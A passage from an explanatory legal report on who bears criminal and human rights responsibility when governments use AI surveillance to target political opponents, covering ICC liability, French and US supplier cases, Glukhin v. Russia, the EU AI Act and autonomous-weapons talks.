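| Official who sets the threshold | Committing the crime jointly, or contributing to a group's crime: Article 25(3)(a) and (d) | Intent for joint commission; for a contribution, knowledge of the group's intention is enough |
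| Officer who detains or kills | Committing the crime directly: Article 25(3)(a) | Intent to do the act, and knowledge of the wider attack on civilians |
| Superior who lets it continue | Failing to prevent or punish: Article 28 | For commanders, that they knew or should have known; for civilians, that they knew or ignored clear information |
| Engineer or manager at a supplier | Assisting, or contributing to a group's crime: Article 25(3)(c) and (d) | The purpose of facilitating the crime, or knowledge of the group's intention |

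Persecution also requires a political or other discriminatory reason.

### The leader's order

A person can be criminally responsible for an order that does not name its victims. In December 1941 Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel signed the Night and Fog decree, under which German forces secretly took suspected resisters from occupied countries to Germany and told their families nothing. Keitel did not pick the individual victims, but the Nuremberg judges counted the decree against him when they sentenced him to death.

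A president who tells the police to detain everyone a model rates as an opponent is in much the same position. He knows that he has ordered detentions for political opposition and that the police will carry them out, even if he does not know how the model weighs phone calls against friendships. If he had told the police to arrest everyone an informer named, he could hardly defend himself by saying that he never understood how the informer chose.

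The leader may also be guilty of committing the crimes, not just ordering them. ICC judges have held that a leader can commit a crime through an organisation whose members obey almost automatically, because he can replace anyone who refuses. Police who receive a name and address and go straight to the door fit that description well.

A minister's best defence is that he asked for something else, such as a list of likely terrorists, and the model gave him journalists. That is plausible when a system is new, but somebody had to give the model examples of the people it should look for. If those examples were people photographed at opposition rallies, the model selected the kind of people the ministry had asked for.

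Each report of arrests that the minister receives also weakens the defence. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable if he should have known of his forces' crimes, but a civilian superior is liable only if he knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. So a general who never opened the arrest reports could be guilty where an interior minister who did the same would not be. Both are liable only if they also failed to take reasonable measures. In 2018 ICC appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. That argument would be harder for a minister who can switch a system off.

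### The official who sets the threshold

An official who lowers the software's cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7 may add thousands of people to a list without ordering or making any arrests. If he helped to plan the campaign and his part was essential to it, he is a joint perpetrator. If he only kept the system running for others, he can still be liable under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers contributing to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends. The ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga on this basis in 2014, for helping to arm the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro.

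What the official knew also determines which crimes he is responsible for. Maurice Papon, a senior French official in wartime Bordeaux, supervised the office that handled the arrest and deportation of Jews. In 1998 a jury convicted him of complicity in their unlawful arrest and detention, but not in their murder. An official who knows that the police jail people on his list is complicit in the jailing, but prosecutors need more evidence to connect him with secret executions.

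### The officer with the list

The officer at the end of the chain benefits most from the system's opacity because, like the police who stopped Ivanov in the Moscow metro, he may not know why it flagged someone. Prosecutors would have to rely on what he witnessed himself, such as a briefing about "extremists" before an election.

An officer cannot excuse a plainly criminal act by pointing to the software. If he tortures a detainee, he knows what he is doing, whatever score the software gave. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so an officer cannot claim that he thought he had to obey one. A software alert is a weaker excuse than an order, so it should not protect him either.

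Suppose, however, that a soldier shoots an unarmed opposition organiser because the screen falsely describes him as an armed fighter who is about to attack. The mistake may clear the soldier, because he did not mean to kill a civilian. It would not clear the official who wrote the label to deceive him, since Article 25(3)(a) covers committing a crime through another person even if that person is not criminally responsible.

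### Purpose or knowledge

The law is least settled for people who supply the means. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute applies to anyone who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal, applying customary law, required only that the assistance had a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper knew it would help. It could therefore convict General Krstić of aiding genocide without proof that he shared the aim of destroying the Bosnian Muslims.

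Suppose an engineer who maintains a face recognition system under contract learns that the police torture the activists it identifies. She disapproves but goes on installing updates to keep her job. She is probably guilty under the knowledge test, but she is not guilty under a strict purpose test, because her purpose was to be paid.

Lawyers disagree about how strict the Rome Statute's test is. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation in Rome, has argued that "purpose" requires only a deliberate act that has the effect of facilitating the crime. Chatham House says people who "purposefully facilitate" a crime, including employees of private companies, are at risk of liability. It advises IT providers, including suppliers of AI tools to armed forces, to consider the risk of complicity when they vet their business. The engineer might also be liable under Article 25(3)(d), which accepts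 knowledge in place of purpose, but only if her work contributed significantly to the crime itself, not just to the police force's general work.

The purpose test protects people who sell ordinary goods to bad customers, such as a cloud company that hosts a ministry's email. The knowledge test already protects most of them, because the help must have a substantial effect and the seller must know of the crime. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the pesticide Zyklon B, and his deputy to death because they had known that the SS was using it to kill people in gas chambers. It acquitted the firm's technician, a subordinate with no influence over the sales. Under a purpose test, all three would probably have gone free, since Tesch wanted to sell gas. The knowledge test is better for systems built or maintained for a known customer.

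Engineers can often truthfully say that they do not know whom their software is used to target, because a ministry may run it on its own computers and the firm that wrote one component may never see a target's name. Support requests, site visits and training sessions are better evidence of what a supplier knew than the model's code.

### The French cases

France has gone furthest in applying the knowledge test to companies, which its courts can prosecute and the ICC cannot. In the leading case, the French company Lafarge kept a cement plant running in northern Syria during the civil war while its subsidiary paid armed groups, including Islamic State. An appeal court threw out the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, reasoning that Lafarge had wanted only to keep the plant open. The Court of Cassation's *Decision* (2021) overturned that ruling. It held that accomplices need only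 know that the perpetrators are committing or will commit crimes against humanity, and that their help makes this easier. They need not belong to the criminal organisation or approve of its crimes. The judges treated Lafarge's commercial aim as a motive, irrelevant to intent, and held that the rule covers companies as well as individuals.

They based this on the 1997 Papon ruling and warned that a stricter test would leave many accomplices unpunished. They cited the minutes of Lafarge's weekly security meetings as evidence of knowledge. The minutes recorded the problem of negotiating with groups that the UN and the United States classed as terrorists.

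On a further appeal in January 2024, the Court of Cassation upheld the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, according to ECCHR (2025), a legal organisation that helped to bring the case. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals of a separate offence, financing terrorism. The court's press release, *16e chambre correctionnelle* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026), puts the payments at 5,593,897 euros. The court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and fined the company 1.125 million euros. It noted that the investigation into crimes against humanity was continuing. All nine have appealed, according to Anadolu Agency's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026).

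Surveillance software can be more directly linked to a crime than money, because it can lead the police to a particular victim. But the Court of Cassation stressed that Lafarge had knowingly paid an organisation "whose purpose is purely criminal". A national police force also investigates ordinary crimes, so selling it software does not prove complicity in the way that paying Islamic State might. Prosecutors would have to show that the supplier knew what the police did to the people the software found.

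They have tried to do so in the case of Amesys, which signed a contract in 2007 to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya equipment for intercepting and analysing communications. FIDH, a human rights federation, filed the complaint with a French partner in 2011. It says Libyan victims told the judges that the security services had watched them, then arrested and tortured them. In 2021 judges charged the company and several of its staff with complicity in torture. The following year the Paris Court of Appeal cancelled the charges against two employees but upheld those against Amesys and its executives, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)*. The case had still not come to trial by April 2025, more than thirteen years after the complaint, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*.

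A second complaint, in 2017, concerned surveillance equipment that the renamed business, Nexa Technologies, sold to Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's government in Egypt. FIDH's *Surveillance & torture in Egypt & Libya* (2021) reported that judges had charged four executives across the two cases, and that the Egyptian charges covered enforced disappearance as well as torture.

A third French company, Qosmos, faced a complaint over technology intended for an interception system in Bashar al-Assad's Syria. Qosmos said it had withdrawn before the system was working, and the judges closed the case without a trial. Even a supplier that knows its customer is abusive is not an accomplice if its equipment never helped to commit a crime.

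### Cisco and the Golden Shield

American courts have now closed the main route for suing suppliers. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued Cisco in 2011, alleging that it had designed the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to identify, detain and torture them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over violations of international law. One of them, a US citizen, also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

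On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* that courts may not create new grounds for suing under the 1789 law. It held that this power belongs to Congress and that such suits interfere with foreign policy. It also held, eight to one, that the 1991 Act does not cover people who merely assist torture, although someone who orders it can still be liable. The majority did not decide whether Cisco had helped to persecute anyone.

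In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court also left open whether a helper must act with purpose or whether knowledge is enough. Cisco had asked it to decide the point, but the court agreed to review only the other two questions. The allegations might have met either test. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, the plaintiffs cited internal files in which Cisco pledged to serve the campaign against Falun Gong, and a later video system that used face recognition to identify members. Cisco denies the allegations, and no court will now test them under the 1789 law.

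Scheffer, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, criticised the court for preventing any effective examination of such claims under federal law. The majority suggested that Congress, the president or "other international actors" might provide redress. For Chinese victims, those actors do not include the ICC, because China has not joined it. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) cites an Associated Press investigation which found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state.

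### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers have argued since the 2000s that nobody can be blamed for some of the harms learning machines cause. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias reasoned that people cannot fairly answer for what they can neither predict nor control, and that the makers and operators of these machines cannot fully predict or control them. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), concluding that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine itself could justly be held responsible. Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle such cases.

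Lawyers who work on digital crimes tend to worry more about evidence. Chatham House considers the Rome Statute technology-neutral but lists practical obstacles: operations are covert, evidence is spread across several countries, and acts are hard to trace to one person.

The argument for a responsibility gap depends on the machine doing something nobody wanted. In Sparrow's main example, an autonomous weapon bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. But a government that sends police after its critics wants the software to find them, so the crime happens when the software works as intended. Identifying the wrong person does little to excuse the government's leader, since unlawful imprisonment is a crime whatever the victim's politics.

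A gap remains in criminal responsibility for carelessness. ICC appeal judges held in 2014 that awareness of a result must amount to virtual certainty, so taking a serious risk is not enough. Suppose a government fighting an armed rebellion uses a model to identify fighters, and 1% of the people it selects are civilians. An official who approves one strike takes a 1% risk of killing a civilian, which is far from certainty. If he approves 2,000 such strikes, he should expect about 20 dead civilians, and the chance of none, if the errors are independent, is about two in a billion. Judges would probably acquit him of intending to kill civilians if they considered each strike separately, but might not if they considered the whole campaign.

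Carelessness can also lead a lawful system to target political opponents. A police force might train a model to predict violence, and the model might then flag opposition journalists because officers had arrested many of them before. If police detain the journalists without checking why they were flagged, it may be impossible to prove that anyone intended to detain people for their politics. Article 28 would cover a military commander who should have noticed, but not a civilian minister who never looked. Bureaucracies have always been negligent in this way, but a model can repeat the same error across a whole country before anyone notices.

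## Which human rights and AI rules restrict such systems, in force or proposed?

Criminal courts usually act after somebody has suffered serious harm, but human rights law and AI regulation can restrict a targeting system earlier, when police use it to identify or follow opponents. The strictest rules are European. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against the use of face recognition on a peaceful protester, and the European Union bans software used to infer people's politics from their faces. But the EU's AI rules exempt national security, and neither institution now has authority over the police in Russia, Belarus, Iran, Myanmar or China.

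| Rule | Whom it binds | Stage it reaches | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | More than 170 states, but not China or Myanmar | All three | The UN Human Rights Committee, which cannot impose penalties |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 46 states; Russia left in 2022 | All three | The European Court of Human Rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the EU | Identification and tracking | National authorities, through fines |
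| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it, once it takes effect | Identification and tracking | A conference of its parties, with no court |
| EU export controls on surveillance tools | Exporters in the EU | Mostly tracking | National licensing authorities |
| Possible rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Action, in armed conflict | Undecided |
| AI companies' usage policies | Their customers | Mostly identification and tracking | The companies themselves |

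### Political opinion in human rights law

Several articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protect political opponents. Article 17 forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, Article 19 protects opinion and expression, and Article 21 protects peaceful assembly. Article 26 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include "political or other opinion", a ground that the Genocide Convention leaves out.

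Governments may limit most of these rights if the limit has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. But Article 19 allows no restriction on the right to hold an opinion. The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the covenant, said in 2011 that harassing or detaining people for their opinions violates this right. Police who visit a man because a model predicted that he dislikes the president probably violate it, even if he has never told anyone what he thinks.

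A government may suspend many of the covenant's rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Article 4 forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. Political opinion is missing from that list, as political groups are from Article II of the Genocide Convention. Other limits narrow this gap, since emergency measures must still be strictly necessary and the Committee holds that no emergency can justify interfering with opinion itself.

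The UN's human rights office applied these principles to face recognition in 2020. It advised authorities not to record people at assemblies unless there are concrete signs of serious crime. It also recommended that an independent body, preferably a court, authorise any use of the technology at a protest. This guidance is not binding on governments.

The covenant is binding but hard to enforce. The Committee hears individual complaints only against states that have accepted the procedure. Iran and the United States have not, and Belarus withdrew from it in 2023. China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, and Myanmar has not joined.

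### *Glukhin v. Russia*

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the authorities were prosecuting over repeated protests. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes what the police did next:

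1. The anti-extremism unit of the metro police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel.
2. Within two days it had worked out who he was and where he lived, although nothing in the images named him.
3. It collected recordings from cameras at the stations he had passed through.
4. On 30 August, police arrested him at a metro station. He said they told him that the face recognition cameras had identified him.

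A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros) for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object" (the cardboard figure).

Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges accepted that they had, because the government offered no other explanation for identifying him so quickly and defended the arrest by citing the decree under which the cameras were installed. This approach to proof will help other victims, since police who keep no records would otherwise be the hardest to challenge.

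The Court then considered whether Russia had respected Glukhin's private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Its reasoning ran as follows:

- Storing data about someone's private life is an interference, whatever the authorities do with it later, and this can include data about what the person did in public.
- Data showing that someone joined a peaceful protest reveals a political opinion and needs extra protection.
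- Face recognition is particularly intrusive, so the state needs strong reasons for using it, and the strongest for using it live.
- Glukhin had committed a minor, non-criminal offence without violence or disruption, so the police had no "pressing social need" to use it on him.

The judges also had strong doubts about Russian law, which allowed the police to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice" and set no limits on whom they could target. In July 2023 the judges found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages.

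In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights expressly declined to decide whether police may ever use face recognition. It treated the technology as highly intrusive but not as inconsistent with fundamental rights (Cocito, 2024), so police looking for a murderer could still justify using it. But a government could not justify using it on protesters simply by raising the penalty for protest, because the judges relied partly on their separate finding that prosecuting Glukhin had violated his freedom of expression.

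The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against simpler forms of surveillance, which together cover most of what an automated tracking system does. In *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011) it ruled against a police database that automatically collected information on a human rights activist's train and air journeys. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) it found that Russia's system for secretly intercepting phone calls lacked adequate safeguards, even though the government defended it on grounds of national security.

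The European Convention on Human Rights no longer protects people in Russia. The European Court of Human Rights can judge only events before 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. Moscow police first stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, some months before that date, so he could have complained to the Court about that stop, but a protester they stop today cannot. Russia has also passed a law refusing to carry out the Court's judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022. This includes the judgment in Glukhin v. Russia, which became final in October 2023.

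### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. They prevent some kinds of targeting before a victim has to go to court. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as amended this year, which sets out the scope and limits of each ban.

One ban applies to software that infers individual people's political opinions, race, religion or trade union membership from biometric data, such as images of their faces. In 2021 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that an algorithm shown one liberal and one conservative face could tell which was which 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data sets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Read broadly, the law enforcement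 exception could allow much of what the ban is meant to prevent. The ban also does not cover inferences from other data, such as messages and contacts, which are a far better guide to a person's politics than their face.

The Act also bans building or expanding face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or camera footage. This makes it harder to identify a stranger in a crowd, but a government seldom needs such a database to identify its own citizens. The police who matched the nurse's face to her identity card photograph would not have broken this rule.

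Police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. They may use it to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban would stop a force from using AI to predict that someone will become a terrorist because of her friends and reading habits. It would not clearly stop a model that predicts whether she will vote for the opposition, because voting is not a crime, so a government might face less legal risk under this ban if it predicts its critics' politics rather than their offences.

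The ban on social scoring may fill part of this gap. It covers systems that evaluate people over time based on their behaviour or predicted characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. A city would probably break the ban if it used a political score to refuse the nurse a promotion, but not if officials kept the score in a file and never used it.

Live face recognition is the subject of the most detailed ban. Police may not use it in public places except, where strictly necessary, for three purposes:

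- searching for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of the crimes listed in an annex to the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may not make a decision that has harmful legal effects on a person based only on a match.

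If Glukhin had protested in an EU country, police could not have used live facial recognition to find him, because failing to notify the authorities of a demonstration is not a listed crime. Terrorism is a listed crime, so the outcome might be different if prosecutors called him a terrorist. A judge would have to approve the search on objective evidence, which is a serious safeguard where judges are independent. The exception still depends partly on what a government chooses to call terrorism, whereas the *Glukhin* judgment does not.

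The ban covers only live recognition, so police could also have identified him afterwards from the Telegram photographs. The Act treats searches of recorded images as "high-risk" and forbids police to use them in an untargeted way with no link to a crime. That rule would matter to people like the Belarusians whom police traced through old protest footage, but it does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for such systems by 16 months, to December 2027. It withdrew none of the existing bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online guide to the changes.

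Hungary has already tested how much the difference between live and recorded images matters. In March 2025 its parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to use face recognition to identify attendees. Police would send still images to a state institute for matching, so the government could argue that this was not live recognition. Civil liberties groups replied that matching could be quick enough to have the same effect. Well over 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and the police announced that they would not punish participants. EU data protection law requires police to show that processing data about political opinions is strictly necessary.

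Breaking an Article 5 ban can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined at all. The 2026 amendment gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, but police are still supervised mainly at the national level. This is a weakness if the national government is doing the targeting.

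### The national security exclusions

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the July amendment did not change this exclusion. A camera network that a security service shares with the traffic police is still covered when used for policing, because it is not used exclusively for national security. But a security service that buys its own system to map an opposition party's supporters can infer their politics from their faces without breaking Article 5.

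The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights and does not undermine democratic processes. The convention does not list banned systems, and it similarly lets parties exclude activities that protect their national security interests.

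This exclusion is wider than the AI Act's because it covers activities "related to" national security, so a system that also has civilian uses might be excluded. It is also narrower, because the excluded activities must still comply with international human rights law, a condition that the AI Act's exclusion does not state. The condition adds little for governments that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, because the Court can already examine their security measures, as it did in *Roman Zakharov*. It is more useful for signatories outside Europe, such as Canada and Japan, which no European court supervises.

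The Council of Europe's AI convention still has little practical effect. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The EU ratified it in May 2026, and Albania became its 21st signatory in June (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan among the states that have signed but not ratified it.

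Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, argue that governments can stretch such exclusions because "national security" is so poorly defined. Their worry is well founded, since Russian and Iranian officials describe protest as extremism or enmity against God. Even under these exclusions, a Polish or French activist whom a security service tracks for her opinions can still rely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, though not on the AI Act. She will have to bring a case after she has been tracked, perhaps without knowing that the system exists.

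African governments have fewer rules of this kind. *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa* (Kayuni, 2026) explains that the African Union's Malabo Convention covers data protection and cybersecurity but not military or security uses of AI, and that few states have ratified it. Most African states import their surveillance technology, often through opaque contracts. Kayuni proposes non-binding principles that call for human control over surveillance-based targeting. The Union could adopt these principles without waiting for a new treaty.

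The law of occupation also protects civilians during a war. The Association of Reintegration of Crimea (2026), a Ukrainian advocacy group, argues that Russia's automated surveillance in Crimea violates Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians' honour, family rights and customs. The article also forbids an occupying power to treat civilians worse because of their political opinion. However, it permits control and security measures that the war makes necessary, so the group goes too far in claiming that mass surveillance as such violates it. There is a much stronger case that singling out people for loyalty to Ukraine does. Russia is still bound by this convention, although it has left the European Convention on Human Rights.

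### Spyware and surveillance exports

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans placing certain AI systems on the EU market or using them in the EU. A European company could apparently still develop such a system for a foreign police force, if nobody in the EU used the system or its results. Export controls are supposed to deal with such sales.

The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses, lets national authorities require a licence to export surveillance tools that may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authorities. The rule covers repression of political opponents as well as ethnic minorities, since "internal repression" does not depend on who the victims are.

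The regulation has two weaknesses. It covers tools specially designed for covert surveillance, a definition that fits phone interception better than visible cameras in a metro station. National authorities also decide on licences, so a government that values the customer may approve the sale. The wider Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls, lists some interception and hacking tools, but it is not binding, and Russia is a member.

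Commercial spyware gives governments access to everything on a phone, so it can reveal an opponent's contacts and location. Harrison and Wisniak note that AI is not currently a fundamental part of Pegasus, the best-known example, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. AI could make the stolen messages much quicker to sort. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangers US security or that foreign governments have used against dissidents. The order did not bar other products, and in August 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE revived a contract with the spyware maker Paragon, whose product had been found on the phones of activists in Italy. An international effort led by Britain and France produced a voluntary code of practice for states in April 2025.

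Other treaties may make exiles easier to find. Harrison and Wisniak warn that agreements on terrorism and cybercrime, including the new UN Convention against Cybercrime, oblige states to cooperate and share information, and that repressive governments can exploit these channels. In late 2025, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution proposing a definition of transnational repression, the term lawyers use for attacks on critics abroad.

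### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons deal with the last stage of targeting, when a machine may select and attack a person. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether the rules will be binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties must agree, so any one can block a text.

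The draft under discussion in March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The aim is to make these weapons comply with the law of war. If states adopt the wording, it would help an opposition organiser whom a drone misidentifies as a fighter, because a person would have to check the target before an attack.

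The draft treaty would do little for an organiser whom the government attacks on purpose. It concerns how much control people have over the weapon, and a minister who approves every name on a list of critics has a lot of control. The law of war already forbids him to attack civilians. The treaty would also apply only in armed conflict, so it would not cover a police drone used against demonstrators in peacetime, or software that only tells officers whom to arrest. Human rights law covers both, through the rights to life and liberty.

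### AI companies and the Pentagon

AI companies also impose limits. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers to use its models for live biometric identification by police in public places, for predicting crime solely from profiles, or for inferring sensitive attributes about people. Several of these limits closely follow Article 5 of the AI Act, but they apply to customers everywhere, including countries outside the Act's reach. OpenAI relied on its policies when it banned the accounts of people who were designing surveillance tools for Chinese security services.

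A company can enforce its policy by closing an account, which takes hours, while a court case takes years. It can do so only if it sees what the customer is doing. A policy also gives victims no right to complain or receive compensation, and the company can change it at any time or make an exception for an important customer.

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to remove such limits from its contract with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, so that the department could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to protect military systems from untrustworthy suppliers.

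Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling lets the military choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic by telling contractors to avoid unrelated business with it.

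A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, summarizes the ruling as meaning that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

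The government can reasonably argue that elected officials and courts should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not be able to withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. But neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance of Americans would be lawful. A company may refuse to help with it, and the government may then buy from a competitor that accepts its terms. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and later added a clause, tied to existing law, against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

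### What "all lawful uses" allows

A contract that permits all lawful uses restricts a customer only as much as the law that governs that customer, so it has the same gaps and its limits change when the law does. Article 5 of the AI Act would make some political profiling unlawful for a European police force, so such a contract would exclude that profiling without mentioning it. The same contract with the Moscow police would have excluded very little in 2019, because Russian law did not limit whom they could search for with face recognition.

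American law falls between these two. Suppose that a federal agency wants to know whether the nurse, now living in Ohio, opposes the government:

1. It reads her public posts, for which it needs no warrant.
2. It buys her phone's location history from a data broker. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get such records from a phone company, but agencies have argued that this does not apply to data they buy.
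3. It matches her face to photographs of a demonstration. No federal statute specifically regulates this.
4. It uses a model to combine the results and rate her as a likely opponent.

Each step may be lawful, and until recently an agency would have needed many analysts to do this for more than a few people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued similarly during the dispute that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life.

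The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it. It also makes a broad exception for records within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish the nurse for her views, as the Boston judge held in the case of the foreign students, but it protects less against surveillance alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people could not sue over the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity merely because its existence discouraged them from speaking. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, treats the mere storage of such data as an interference with the right to private life.

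Congress could require agencies to get a court order for data that they now buy from brokers. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Earlier bills to suspend federal use of face recognition did not pass the House. Some states regulate surveillance themselves, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Harrison and Wisniak object that the order threatens these state safeguards without replacing them with comprehensive federal rules.

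## What can treaty drafters learn from Lemkin's objection?

A treaty is much harder to undo than American limits on surveillance, which a new president or Congress can loosen quickly. Governments are now negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity whose draft protects political opponents by name. Lemkin's argument about ratification is a poor reason to remove that protection, because the governments most wary of the treaty object mainly to other parts of it. His argument is stronger against a proposal to drop the connection requirement, but the events of 1948 suggest that even then supporters should not concede before anyone has promised something in return.

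### The draft and its timetable

The International Law Commission finished its draft articles in 2019. In December 2024, General Assembly Resolution 79/122 made them the basis for negotiation, along with any amendments governments proposed. According to the International Commission of Jurists (2026), the resolution also set the timetable. A Preparatory Committee met from 19 to 30 January 2026 and will meet again for four days in 2027. The treaty conference will then sit for three weeks in early 2028 and three more in 2029.

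Sadat (2026), in *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group*, explains that the Commission took its definition of crimes against humanity from the Rome Statute, with three changes. Apart from deleting the definition of gender, it never considered the merits of any proposals to change the definition further. The present talks are therefore governments' first chance since 1998 to argue about the definition itself.

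Governments had until 30 April 2026 to submit amendments for the compiled text. Raman (2026), in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*, counts 64 documents from 62 states and entities, and notes that about two thirds of the UN's members sent nothing. The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* lists submissions from Russia, China and Iran, but none from the United States, India, Myanmar or Belarus. Any government can still propose amendments until the conference adopts a text.

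Draft article 2 covers "persecution against any identifiable group or collectivity" on political grounds, as well as racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender grounds. But the persecution must take place "in connection with any act referred to in this paragraph", which means another crime against humanity. As Poland's *Proposals of Amendments to the Draft Articles* points out, this is stricter than the Rome Statute, which also accepts a link to a war crime. If an occupying army barred a party's supporters from work and looted their homes, the link to looting would satisfy the Rome Statute but not the draft, because looting is a war crime but not a crime against humanity.

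In other ways the draft would give political victims more than they have now:

- A state would have to prosecute or extradite a suspect found on its territory, even if the crime took place elsewhere.
- States would have to prevent crimes against humanity as well as punish them.
- Civilian superiors would be liable if they "had reason to know" of their subordinates' crimes, the standard that already applies to military commanders.
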